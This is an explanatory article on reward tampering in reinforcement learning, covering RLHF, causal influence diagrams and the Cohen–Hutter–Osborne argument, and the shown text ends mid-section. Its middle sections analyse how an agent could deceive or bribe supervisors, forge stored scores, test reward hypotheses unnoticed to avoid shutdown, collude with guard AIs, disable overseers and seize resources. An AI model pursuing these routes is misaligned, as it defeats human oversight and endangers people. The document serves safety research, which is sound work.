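# Reinforcement learning from a supervising human and the incentive to intervene in the reward

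## How a machine learns from a human teacher, and where its reward comes from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it a high numerical score, called the reward. Engineers have used it to build programs that play games and control robots, and more recently to shape how chatbots answer questions. For many tasks nobody can write down a formula for good work, so a person conveys the goal by showing the program what to do or by scoring what it does. The score reaches the program through a person and some equipment, and a program that can influence either of them may get a higher score that way than by doing the task. Researchers in AI safety study when a training method creates this incentive, how designers can remove it, and whether real systems act on it.

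### The learning problem

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the program that learns, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the agent receives an observation (such as a camera image or a line of text), chooses an action and receives a reward, a single number. A policy is a rule that maps what the agent has observed so far to its next action, and the agent learns by changing its policy so that the rewards rise. Unlike a program in supervised learning, which studies examples that include the correct answer, the agent is not told which action would have been right. It therefore has to explore some of the time, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict.

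The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a small example: an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its reward at each step equals the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The agent's objective is to make the expected sum of its rewards as large as possible. Many algorithms weight the sum so that later rewards count for less:

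r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps after the next one counts for about 35 per cent of its full value. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Other algorithms cut the sum off after a fixed number of steps. Either way, the agent has a planning horizon, the stretch of future over which rewards affect its choices. An agent with a long horizon will give up reward now to collect more later, and the formula doesn't restrict how that later reward comes about.

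### Teaching by demonstration

An engineer can write the reward function by hand when the goal is easy to state, as in chess. The goal is harder to state for tasks such as doing household chores or writing a sound argument. Training for these tasks relies on a supervisor, a person who demonstrates, scores or compares behaviour so that the system can learn from it.

The simplest method is imitation. The supervisor performs the task, a computer records each situation and the action the supervisor took in it, and the program learns to predict the action from the situation. This is supervised learning, and it involves no reward. The program learns what the supervisor does but gets no information about why.

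Inverse reinforcement learning infers from behaviour a reward function that would explain it. In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng used this idea in a method they called apprenticeship learning. It describes each state s by a list of measurable features φ(s), such as a car's speed, its lane and the gap to the vehicle ahead, and assumes that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of them, w·φ(s), where w is the list of weights. If μ(π) is the discounted total of each feature that a policy π can expect to accumulate, then the policy's expected total reward is w·μ(π). The demonstrations give an estimate of the same feature totals for the expert. The algorithm repeatedly finds the weights under which the expert's expected reward exceeds that of every policy found so far by the widest margin, then runs reinforcement learning with those weights to find a new policy. It stops when no weights of limited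 size give the expert a lead of more than a small margin ε over all the policies found so far. Some mixture of those policies then has an expected reward within ε of the expert's under any such weights, including the true ones, even though the algorithm may never have identified them.

The method behind that guarantee has limitations. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano points out that the inferred "reward function" works as a classifier that separates the human from the machine, so the method is a form of imitation that uses reinforcement learning as a tool. It will never outperform the expert, and it reproduces every quirk of the demonstration that a weighted sum of features can measure. Christiano gives the example of a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the agent cannot learn to do so. The weights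 may settle on star-collecting because it distinguishes the human from the agent, and an agent trained on them may score very few points even if it could have matched the human's score.

A learner can outperform its teacher if it has another source of information about the goal. *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* (Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, 2011) builds on an earlier protocol in which teacher and learner take turns. The agent attempts the task from some starting state, and the teacher may then demonstrate from the same state. The agent observes every state change and reward in both its own attempts and the teacher's. If the task is to open a combination lock with n binary digits, for example, an agent on its own may need up to 2ⁿ attempts, more than a million for 20 digits, while a single demonstration reveals the combination. To keep the teacher from demonstrating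 things the agent could find out for itself, Walsh and his co-authors had the agent announce before each attempt how much reward it expected to earn. The teacher demonstrated only when that amount was clearly less than the teacher's own policy would earn.

The experiment used a variant of Wumpus World, a small hunting game, with five locations in a row. The agent lost 5 points for a live monster and gained 2 for each berry it picked. The teacher hunted optimally but ignored the berries. The agent discovered the berries by itself but could not work out where to shoot from, so the reward it expected fell and the teacher stepped in with several demonstrations. The agent then learned a policy that both killed the monster and picked berries. Another learner, which relied more on the teacher, hunted well but rarely learned about the berries.

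The agent surpassed its teacher because the game rewarded it for collecting berries, whether or not the teacher cared about them. The reward function was a fixed part of the game that the agent could not change. Apprentice-style reinforcement learning, in which the supervisor provides the information about the goal during training, loses that protection once the supervisor also provides the rewards. Even in the protocol of Walsh and colleagues, the agent has one way to influence the teacher, which is to overstate its expectations and so keep the teacher away. The protocol works as intended because the algorithm announces the estimate it actually plans with.

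### Teaching by scores and comparisons

A supervisor can also watch the agent and enter a numerical reward after each action. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as one case of a more general arrangement, in which a person sits between the agent and the environment and can alter the agent's actions and the observations and rewards it receives. In their example, a grid with lava pits, the person blocks the agent when it tries to step into the lava, leaves it where it was and sends a reward of −200 or lower. The agent receives no sign that anyone intervened, so it can't tell whether the person or the lava caused the result. Abel and colleagues used programs in place of people in their own experiments, because a live person would have slowed training too much, so how people score has to be studied separately.

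Consistent numbers are hard to give, and choosing the better of two attempts is often easier. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, builds on such choices. People look at pairs of answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. From these records a second program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r, usually on the assumption that

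probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Under this formula, A wins about 73 per cent of the time with a one-point lead and about 95 per cent with a three-point lead. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the chatbot's policy towards answers with higher scores. Most versions subtract a penalty that grows as the chatbot's answers drift from those it gave before this stage, which limits how far it can specialise in answers the reward model overrates. The chatbot therefore learns from the supervisor's judgement indirectly, through a model that can score far more answers than a person could.

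OpenAI released RL-Teacher, a small open version of this pipeline with fewer than 1,000 lines of Python, not counting the agents. It has a web page where people give feedback, a predictor that learns from the feedback which actions a person would approve of, and an example agent that trains on the predictor's output. OpenAI's sample command for starting an experiment requires 175 labels before the agent starts training.

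More recent pipelines can automate even more of the scoring. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), a language model learns to correct or retract statements, and its reward comes from a sequence of automated checks. An illegible or badly formatted attempt gets −0.2, and an insubstantial one gets 0. A correction that passes gets a score between 0.1 and 0.95 from a probe, a small predictor that reads a network's internal activity. If the correction fails a stricter check of substance, its score is capped at 0.65. People wrote these rules and chose the maximum scores, but they don't score individual attempts themselves.

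### The supervisor and the screen

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe an agent whose every action is text on a screen. A human operator reads the text, then types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Cohen and colleagues note that an automatic scorer could handle simple tasks. They include a person to widen the range of tasks, since a person can judge a research proposal, for which nobody knows how to program a reward. They do not count the person's presence as a safety measure.

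Suppose an agent's job is to repair faulty software. The supervisor views each repair and its test results on a screen and types a score from 0 to 1. The computer saves the score in a file, which the learning algorithm reads to adjust the agent's policy. The reward process includes everything between the state of the software and the number the algorithm receives, and each step gives the agent an opportunity to intervene.

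| Link | What normally happens | How the agent could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Work to screen | The screen shows the repaired program and its test results | Change the display, or the test results behind it, so that a broken program looks sound |
| Screen to judgement | The supervisor reads and forms an opinion | Deceive, flatter, bribe or threaten the supervisor |
| Judgement to keyboard | The supervisor types 0.4 | Take over the keyboard, or persuade someone else to type a higher score |
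| Keyboard to file | The computer stores 0.4 | Overwrite the stored score with 1 |
| File to learner | The algorithm reads 0.4 and updates the policy | Alter the program that reads the file so that it returns 1 every time |

A reward model adds another link to the pipeline, between the file and the learner. Interference can then spread further, because a reward model trained on a few corrupted judgements will carry the error into its scores for work that no supervisor has looked at.

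The links near the end of the chain matter even when the agent has no direct access to the machine. Cohen and colleagues imagine an agent that tricks the operator into starting a process after the operator leaves the room. That process later changes the memory cell where the computer stores the reward. An agent might consider this because its past data cannot show whether its reward is the score the operator gives or the score the computer stores. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, the two have always been the same number. These two possibilities are an example of the distal and proximal hypotheses, on which the formal argument about advanced learners depends.

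### Tampering, gaming and incentive

The intended reward is the number that would track the task the designers want done, and the observed reward is the number that actually reaches the agent. The two match when a sound repair is scored at 0.9, but differ when the repair is broken and the file contains a forged 1. Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering as inappropriate influence by the agent on its own reward process. They distinguish it from gaming, in which the agent exploits a badly designed reward without changing the reward process. If the supervisor has promised 0.1 for every test that passes, an agent that writes ten trivial tests is gaming the rule, while an agent that edits the file to record ten passes is tampering.

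An agent can tamper with its reward in several ways. Input tampering falsifies the information on which the reward depends, as when the agent doctors the display. Feedback tampering influences the supervisor's feedback and so changes what the reward function becomes. For instance, an agent might talk the supervisor into approving a kind of repair that the reward model then learns to favour. The agent may also directly change the code that computes the reward, or the output of that code. Many writers call this wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed a button for stimulation and forgot to eat. Everitt and colleagues give the example of Super Mario, some versions of which have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use this bug to set its own score.

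Gaming and tampering are hardest to tell apart when the agent influences the supervisor's judgement. Cohen and colleagues observe that their agent has an incentive to give a convincing answer, and that training favours a correct one only as far as the operator can recognise it. Using a confident tone that happens to please the supervisor looks like gaming, because the supervisor's standards stay the same, whereas a campaign to change those standards looks like tampering. Everitt and colleagues propose that an agent tampers with the reward function if it breaks a condition that the user relied on, explicitly or not, in expecting the reward function to be correct. This test is sensible, but its result depends on what the user took for granted, so two people may classify the same flattering message differently. Everitt and colleagues also mention a suggestion by the computer scientist Stuart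 Russell that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to produce more "likes". If that is true, and if the algorithms' task was to serve useful content, they would count it as tampering by systems already in use.

In this literature, an agent has an incentive to influence something if doing so would raise its score. This depends on the objective and the environment, not on what a given system can do or tends to do. In the software example, suppose that each honest repair earns 0.7, and that the agent could gain access to the score file by going without reward for ten repairs, then collect 1 for each repair afterwards. Over h repairs, honest work earns 0.7h and tampering earns h − 10, so tampering earns more once h reaches 34. An agent that plans over 20 repairs therefore has no incentive to tamper in this way, while one that plans over 100 would earn 90 by tampering and 70 by honest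 work. A lock on the file would change this calculation, as would a good chance that the supervisor will notice and shut the agent down. The incentive can also disappear if the agent acts inside a closed simulation and a separate machine computes its reward, because its actions may then have no way to affect the scoring.

An agent with an incentive to tamper with its reward may be unable to act on it, because it would have to find a way to tamper and then carry out the plan. Everitt and colleagues judged that most reinforcement learning agents at the time of writing lacked the capability for serious tampering. They left open how much understanding it would take, since an agent might stumble on a working method without grasping why it works. Even a capable agent may not act on the incentive. Training shapes a policy from the rewards the agent happened to receive, so an agent that never came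 across a way to tamper during training may not use one later.

Researchers study the incentive to intervene in the reward with proofs and causal diagrams, which rely only on the objective and the environment. Experiments in small simulated worlds check that reasoning and show which algorithms find a way to intervene when one exists. Studies of human evaluators measure how easily an agent's output can mislead a supervisor, which affects whether an attempt would succeed. Tests that leave a language model an open route to its reward show both its ability and its behavior, though under conditions the experimenters chose. The only evidence of behavior in ordinary use comes from records of frontier models and deployed products, where it is usually harder to establish why a system did what it did.

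## The formal argument that an advanced learner will intervene in its reward

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave an idealised learner a "delusion box", which sits between the agent and its environment and rewrites the agent's observations using a program the agent supplies. They compared four agents. The reinforcement learner uses the box to set its reward to 1 at every step. An agent with a fixed goal feeds itself observations that satisfy the goal, and an agent that tries to predict its inputs makes them easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because observations it creates itself teach it little about the world. In the same year, Daniel Dewey argued that a reinforcement learner pursues the reward itself rather than the human goals behind it. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discussed the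 problem under the name "wireheading", and *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) still cites Bostrom when it defines the term.

Ring and Orseau's argument about the reinforcement learner compares two expected rewards. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to having a delusion box, and r̄ the average reward it would earn without using one. Using the box earns more than P. Leaving it alone earns less than P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would receive the maximum reward of 1 in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. This threshold is about 0.77 if ordinary work earns 0.7. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be that confident. They do not explain why an agent that has always earned its reward by ordinary work would look for another source.

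Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that plans over a long period, has to learn how its environment works, and learns its goal from observations such as rewards. They argue that these observations are ambiguous, and that trying to resolve the ambiguity will lead the agent to intervene in its reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, had already described an incentive to gain arbitrary power in order to control the reward. The 2022 paper sets out the assumptions that lead to that conclusion.

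### The box and the camera

The thought experiment rules out the familiar problem of designers rewarding the wrong thing. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says that a feed of economic data over the internet would make no difference, because some physical system always has to carry the number to the agent. He also dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that designers could avoid the problem by specifying the reward more carefully, when the number on the box is already right.

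After some experience, the agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways. The distal hypothesis is that reward equals the number the box displays, and the proximal hypothesis is that reward equals the number the camera sees. (The names refer to distance from the agent's own computation.) As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have matched at every step, so both hypotheses fit the data perfectly. But an agent that is sure of the distal hypothesis will try to improve the world, while one that is sure of the proximal hypothesis will try to control what the camera sees.

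In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter describe an experiment that distinguishes the two hypotheses. The agent puts a sheet of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the paper shows 1, the distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal hypothesis predicts 1. The agent receives 1, so it can no longer believe that its rewards have always matched the box. In the version in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a person replaces the box. The agent earns reward when its camera detects a human smile, and it glues a photograph of a smiling person to the lens.

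The result of the experiment follows from what reward means in reinforcement learning, which is whatever number the algorithm receives and learns from. Interference between the box and the agent can stop the reward from matching the box, but the reward always matches the number that arrives. By the same reasoning, further experiments could refute the camera hypothesis in favour of the hypothesis that the reward equals the signal in a wire behind the camera, or the value in a certain memory cell. The last hypothesis in this chain is that the sending of the reward itself satisfied the designers, and Cohen and colleagues remark that "no observation can refute that".

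A scientist who found a sheet of paper in front of an instrument would throw out the reading rather than conclude that the instrument was meant to measure paper. To reason like this, the agent must treat the number it receives as only evidence of a true reward. Designers might try to provide a true reward by defining it as a function of the state of the world, whether or not the agent can observe that state. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* finds that this setting is in general unlearnable, even if the agent can never make an irreversible mistake. Two worlds can produce identical observations but different hidden rewards, and the agent then cannot learn from experience which world it is in. The designers would have to build in some assumption about how observations relate to the true reward. Learning the goal from a person's behaviour does not automatically help, since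 Cohen and colleagues find an analogous failure in approximate solutions to assistance games, where a human and a machine share a goal that only the human knows.

### The six assumptions

The experiment with the paper shows what an agent would learn if it ran the test. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne need six assumptions to conclude that an advanced agent will run it, and that people will suffer for it:

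1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, weighing the costs and benefits of learning more.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the proximal hypothesis and in favour of the distal one.
4. An experiment that separates the two hypotheses costs it little.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably bring it about.
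6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win.

Under the first assumption, the agent will think of the proximal hypothesis. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen gives the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend its first few plays of each game working out what earns points. People can think of the camera as a possible source of reward, so an agent that is better than people at this kind of reasoning should think of it too. The assumption fails for narrow tasks in which an agent can do well by following a fixed policy, without working out anything new. Some alignment researchers object more broadly that training need not produce a system that pursues reward.

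The second assumption gives the agent a reason to find out which explanation is correct, rather than notice both and carry on working. Cohen has designed an agent that does not satisfy this assumption. It judges each plan by the worst outcome that any reasonably plausible hypothesis predicts, so it avoids doing anything very new. Cohen expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy the assumption, unless designers make a special effort to prevent it.

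The third assumption, which keeps the proximal hypothesis plausible, fails for a chess program. The program's experience consists only of boards and moves. "Winning earns reward" explains that experience far more simply than a hypothesis involving a planet, a computer that simulates chess and hardware that registers the wins. A rational program would spend no time on the longer hypothesis, and would struggle to test it through chess moves. By contrast, an agent whose job already requires it to understand computers, cameras and people can describe the camera hypothesis using concepts it needs anyway, so the hypothesis adds little complexity. The assumption may therefore hold for an agent in one job but not in another.

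The fourth assumption, that experimenting loses the agent little reward, depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If a myopic learner cares only about its next five rewards, a one-step test uses up a fifth of them. The assumption also fails if the agent receives no more rewards, as when a model has finished training and earns none in use, because then no experiment can distinguish the hypotheses. Cohen expects such models to be of limited use in some settings, because certain tasks require an agent to learn what counts as success while it works.

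The last two assumptions extend the argument from intervention to catastrophe. The fifth is that some plan for securing the reward permanently probably exists. This assumption is false if the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world, as when the agent can only display text in a sealed room and stops earning reward before anyone leaves. The sixth is that the agent will defeat the people who try to stop it, which is false if it is no more capable than they are. The remedies Cohen and colleagues discuss, such as myopia and imitation of humans, are meant to make at least one of the six assumptions false.

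### What a test is worth

A numerical example shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.7 per step, while intervening earns 1 per step if the proximal hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. The agent gives the hypothesis a prior probability of 0.1 and can find out whether it is true by intervening for one step. If the agent had to choose permanently between working and intervening, it would work, because intervening has an expected reward of only 0.1 per step. It would choose to intervene only if its prior were above 0.7.

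The possibility of a test changes the decision. With probability 0.1 the test succeeds, and the agent collects 1 on that step and every later one. With probability 0.9 the test earns nothing, and the agent goes back to work having lost a single step. Over 1,000 steps, testing first has an expected total of

0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 999 ≈ 729

compared with 700 for working throughout. For any prior p and any number of steps h, testing pays if

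0.3 × p × h > 0.7 × (1 − p)

The left side is the extra reward the agent can expect from a successful test, and the right side is the honest reward it can expect to lose through a failed one.

| Steps | Work throughout | Test first, with a prior of 0.1 | Prior above which testing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 6.7 | 0.19 |
| 21 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 70 | 72.4 | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 729.4 | 0.0023 |
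| 1,000,000 | 700,000 | 729,999 | 0.0000023 |

With a prior of 0.1, testing is worthwhile only beyond 21 steps. For an agent that discounts an endless series of rewards, it becomes worthwhile at a discount factor of about 0.952, so an agent with γ = 0.9 keeps working and one with γ = 0.99 runs the test. An agent with a long future should investigate even a hypothesis it considers very unlikely. Ring and Orseau's agent needed to be about 77 per cent sure of its delusion box before their argument applied, but over 1,000 steps a prior of 0.25 per cent is enough to make an agent look for a delusion box. The agent expects to earn 729, but if nobody reacts it will earn 1,000, because the number that arrives always agrees with the proximal hypothesis.

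People may well react to the test, and this can change which choice is better for the agent. Suppose the operators might notice the test and switch the agent off, after which it earns nothing. With a prior of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, honest work is the better choice if this risk exceeds about 4 per cent. A longer horizon hardly changes this figure, because the agent risks all its future reward on the test. The agent therefore needs an experiment that people will overlook or consider harmless. Cohen thinks a brilliant agent can usually find one with little expected loss. This is plausible for an agent with many possible actions, but it is a judgement about ingenuity that nobody has proved. The agent may not need to arrange the experiment itself. If a smudge on the lens turns a 0.3 into a 0.8, the agent gets the same evidence by accident, without any risk.

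### Whether training could exclude the proximal hypothesis

One of the interviewers at Hear This Idea suggests that designers run the experiment themselves during training, by holding sheets of paper in front of the camera and telling the agent that the resulting rewards do not count. Cohen replies that the problem is how they tell it. Suppose they press a button that marks a reward as invalid. The distal hypothesis still fits the valid rewards, because the agent has thrown out every reading that contradicted it. But so does a revised proximal hypothesis that reward equals the number the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. This hypothesis can predict anything for the marked steps, because the agent receives no valid reward on those steps to check it against.

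The agent can still test the two hypotheses against each other by covering the camera when nobody is pressing the button, and the distal hypothesis will again turn out to be wrong. The designers have also given the agent something else to control, because if it comes to believe the revised hypothesis, it will benefit from keeping people away from the button.

The revised hypothesis does, however, take longer to describe than the one about the button, so a learner that prefers simple explanations will give it a lower prior. In AIXI, the idealised reinforcement learner on which Ring and Orseau based their agents, each extra binary digit in a hypothesis's program halves its weight. In the numerical example, testing would no longer be worthwhile over 1,000 steps if the proximal hypothesis needed nine more digits than the distal one. The extra length needed grows slowly with the horizon, to 19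 digits for a million steps and 29 for a billion.

Designers cannot add ten or twenty digits at will. A thousand training examples with a thousand different sheets of paper do not make the proximal hypothesis a thousand times more complicated, because the single exception "unless someone is pressing the button" covers them all. To do better, the designers would have to mark invalid rewards in a way that has no short description, and the agent would still have to understand the marks. Cohen considers it an open question whether such an approach could produce a large enough bias, and would like people to investigate it.

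Some trained agents do seem to have strong biases of this general kind. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes an agent that earned its reward in a video game by collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway. Both "collect the coin" and "reach the end" fitted its training, and it had settled on the second without testing the first. This counts against the assumption that an agent will keep an open mind, at least for agents like this one. However, it gives designers no reassurance, because the bias favoured the wrong hypothesis.

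Cohen regards this kind of behaviour as a limit on what an agent can do. A more advanced agent in the changed level would try one explanation, see what reward it got and correct itself. Cohen suspects that the agents in some of these experiments couldn't do this because they could no longer see their rewards. The reply is convincing for an agent that keeps learning as it works. But if a system stops learning before people start using it, the biases it acquired in training may be all that matters.

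### From intervening to seizing resources

Suppose the agent has run its test and now aims to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible. A sheet of paper will not be enough, because people will remove it and switch the agent off, so the agent has to stop them from interfering. After that it still faces risks from asteroids, cosmic rays and equipment failure, which it can always reduce further by using more energy. Cohen says that if the agent could cut the chance of losing its reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, it would do so, since nothing in its objective penalizes energy use. People also need energy, for example to grow food. Cohen and Hutter conclude in The Conversation that the agent would compete with humanity for every usable joule on Earth and leave too little for people to survive.

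Ring and Orseau's work supports the first part of this reasoning. They considered agents whose program the environment can overwrite. In a simplified case, an agent with a delusion box either keeps its program or becomes a "simpleton" that makes the box output only zeros. The optimal reinforcement learner then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code, because the box guarantees it full reward and its program is the only thing it can lose. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* likewise argues that tampering is the optimal behaviour and implies self-preservation. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) treats control of the reward channel as a motive for conflict separate from the need for physical resources. If that is right, an AI with plenty of its own energy, perhaps in space, could still have a reason to act against the people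 who control its feedback.

An agent may not need all the energy on Earth to protect itself. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might reach a safe state before using the box by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. Cohen would answer that an agent in hiding is less secure than one in full control. But Cohen also points out that an agent that is almost certain of full reward should be wary of doing things that nobody has done before, such as taking apart its own computer, because something might go wrong. The same caution applies to building a fortress. Cutting the risk from one in a million to one in ten million gains the agent less than one chance in a million, so a construction project with a larger chance of damaging the camera would not be worth it. An agent might therefore stop well short of using all available energy, but it would still be dangerous to people, because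 by then it would already have disabled anyone who could switch it off.

The pressure to keep gathering resources also depends on how the reward accumulates. The camera gives a reward of up to 1 at every step without end, so the agent always has more reward to protect. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) analyses a reward with a fixed ceiling. The agent has three needs, such as the need to see something new, and it gains reward when their combined level falls and loses reward when that level rises. These gains and losses can never add up to more than the starting level of 0.75. The agent can tamper by taking a special action that resets all its needs to zero, but it also earns a separate reward for finishing its task. In calculations for a small grid world, the best policy tampers once or twice and then finishes the task, and tampering adds less than 0.05 to its total.

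This result describes the best possible policy, and a learning algorithm may find a different one. The ceiling also holds only because the agent can change the needs but not the formula that turns them into reward. An agent that could rewrite the formula could remove the ceiling and would be in the same position as the agent with the camera. Still, Metoyer's analysis shows that the ability to tamper does not by itself give an agent a reason to abandon its task, let alone to take over the world.

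The assumptions that takeover is possible and that the agent would win matter more than their place at the end of the list suggests. Suppose a successful attempt brings a reward of 1 at every later step, and a failed one ends in shutdown and no reward. An agent that earns 0.7 per step by honest work should make the attempt only if its chance of success is above 70 per cent, and an agent that earns 0.95 needs a chance above 95 per cent. Cohen accepts that doing anything that looks bad to people is a poor strategy for an agent that cannot take over, since they will switch it off. Such an agent may be fully convinced of the proximal hypothesis and still do its job, apart from any tampering it can hide, so its good behaviour would reveal little about what it would do with more power.

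The possibility assumption takes the lack of a proof that something is impossible as a reason to think it possible. This is a sensible default for a designer who needs to guarantee safety, but the lack of a proof is weak evidence about any particular plan. One of Cohen's interviewers observes that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agrees that it is very hard and makes the claim only for agents far more capable than people. It is uncertain how far beyond today's systems such an agent would be. Cohen says building one could plausibly take another 80 years, though that would be surprising.

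Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, gives a mathematical reason to doubt that the agent must win. Ismail calls an AI superhuman only if it outperforms a representative human in at least one game, the human outperforms it in none, and experts never judge its play below average. Ismail proves that no such AI can exist if the human is rational and can read the AI's strategy, while the AI cannot simulate the human's brain. The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to stop or to let a shared pot grow. Perfectly logical players would stop at once, but real people usually continue and earn more. An AI that stops immediately therefore plays worse than an average person. If the AI tends to continue, a human who knows its strategy can choose the best moment to stop and so outperform it.

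The theorem poses only a narrow challenge to Cohen, Hutter and Osborne. Their argument depends on the agent winning one particular contest, for control of its reward, and the agent could win that contest even if it lost at the centipede game. It would also have a strong reason to hide its plans, and Ismail acknowledges that the human's advantage is no longer certain without access to the AI's strategy. The result does suggest that being able to read an AI's plans could matter as much as matching its intelligence.

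People could also use other AI systems to restrain the agent. Cohen doubts that this would work if the guards are reinforcement learners that satisfy the same assumptions. An agent more advanced than its guards could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. Two equally capable agents could also cooperate, since a system that deflects comets would protect the rewards of both. Designers might set two agents against each other, so that one gains only when the other loses. Cohen considers this unstable, because the balance would collapse as soon as one agent gained an advantage, for instance by winning the trust of the people involved. These objections depend on the guards seeking reward in the same way as the agent they watch, so they do not apply to a guard that has no incentive to control its own reward.

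## Causal diagrams: which training objectives create the incentive

Designers can change an agent's incentives by changing what it maximises. To compare possible objectives, researchers use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of the ways an agent's decisions can affect its score. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) used them in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* to work out which parts of the environment an agent could benefit from observing and which from controlling. If an agent could benefit from controlling its own reward mechanism, the designers need to protect the mechanism or choose a different objective.

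### Reading a diagram

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. Square decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, diamond-shaped utility nodes stand for the quantities whose expected sum the agent maximises, and round chance nodes stand for everything else. A solid arrow from X to Y means X may affect Y. A dotted arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means the agent knows the value at the other end when it decides. Each chance or utility node has a probability distribution that depends on the nodes with arrows into it. The agent supplies the distributions for the decision nodes by choosing a policy.

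Suppose the software-repair agent can affect its supervisor's standards as well as the program it is repairing. The diagram then has two routes from action to reward:

action → program → supervisor's score → reward

action → supervisor's standards → supervisor's score → reward

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues as a means to a higher score. Influencing X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path, a chain of arrows leading from a decision through X to a utility node. The supervisor's standards lie on such a path. The supervisor's mood before the agent starts work may also affect the score, but no arrow leads to it from the agent's action, so the agent has no incentive to influence it.

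Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give an exact definition for problems with a single decision. Let U be the agent's total utility, and let U(X_d) be its total utility if X takes the value it would have had under decision d while the agent otherwise follows an optimal policy. The agent has an incentive to control X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U(X_d) | what the agent observes] ≠ E[U | what the agent observes]

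A diagram provably allows this incentive if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. If the path exists, some choice of probabilities creates the incentive, but the real system may have different probabilities. For example, an agent gains nothing by tampering with a reward function that already gives the maximum reward in every state, even though the diagram still contains the path. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive whatever the probabilities are, but it cannot prove that one is present or show how strong it is.

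In multi-step problems, analysts can assume a policy for the agent's later actions and treat the current choice as the only decision. *MONA* (2025) uses the path rule to compare an ordinary reinforcement learner with a myopic one. The ordinary learner can have an incentive to control every later state and reward, while the myopic learner can have one only for the state and rewards that immediately follow its action.

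A second rule applies when every path from X to the agent's utility passes through one of the agent's later actions. The agent can then benefit from influencing X only by making it more informative. For example, a repair agent might ask its supervisor a clearer question because the answer will help it choose its next repair.

### A reward function the agent can change

The reward-tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues applies these rules to a Markov decision process in which the reward function can change. At step t, the world is in state S_t and the agent's computer runs a reward function Θ_t. The designers intended a reward function Θ*, which may differ from Θ_t. R(S; Θ) is the reward that Θ assigns to state S, so the observed reward is R(S_t; Θ_t) and the intended reward is R(S_t; Θ*).

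Their example adds three special tiles to the grid of rocks and diamonds. Two of the tiles hold the parameters of the reward function:

observed reward = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

When the agent stands on a parameter tile, that parameter switches between −1 and +1. The third tile is the user, who sets θ_diamond to +1 and θ_rock to −1, the intended values, whenever the agent visits. The game starts with a faulty reward function that favours rocks. The designers expect the agent to visit the user and stay off the parameter tiles.

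A standard learner at step k maximises the sum of the rewards it will actually receive:

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t), over all later steps t

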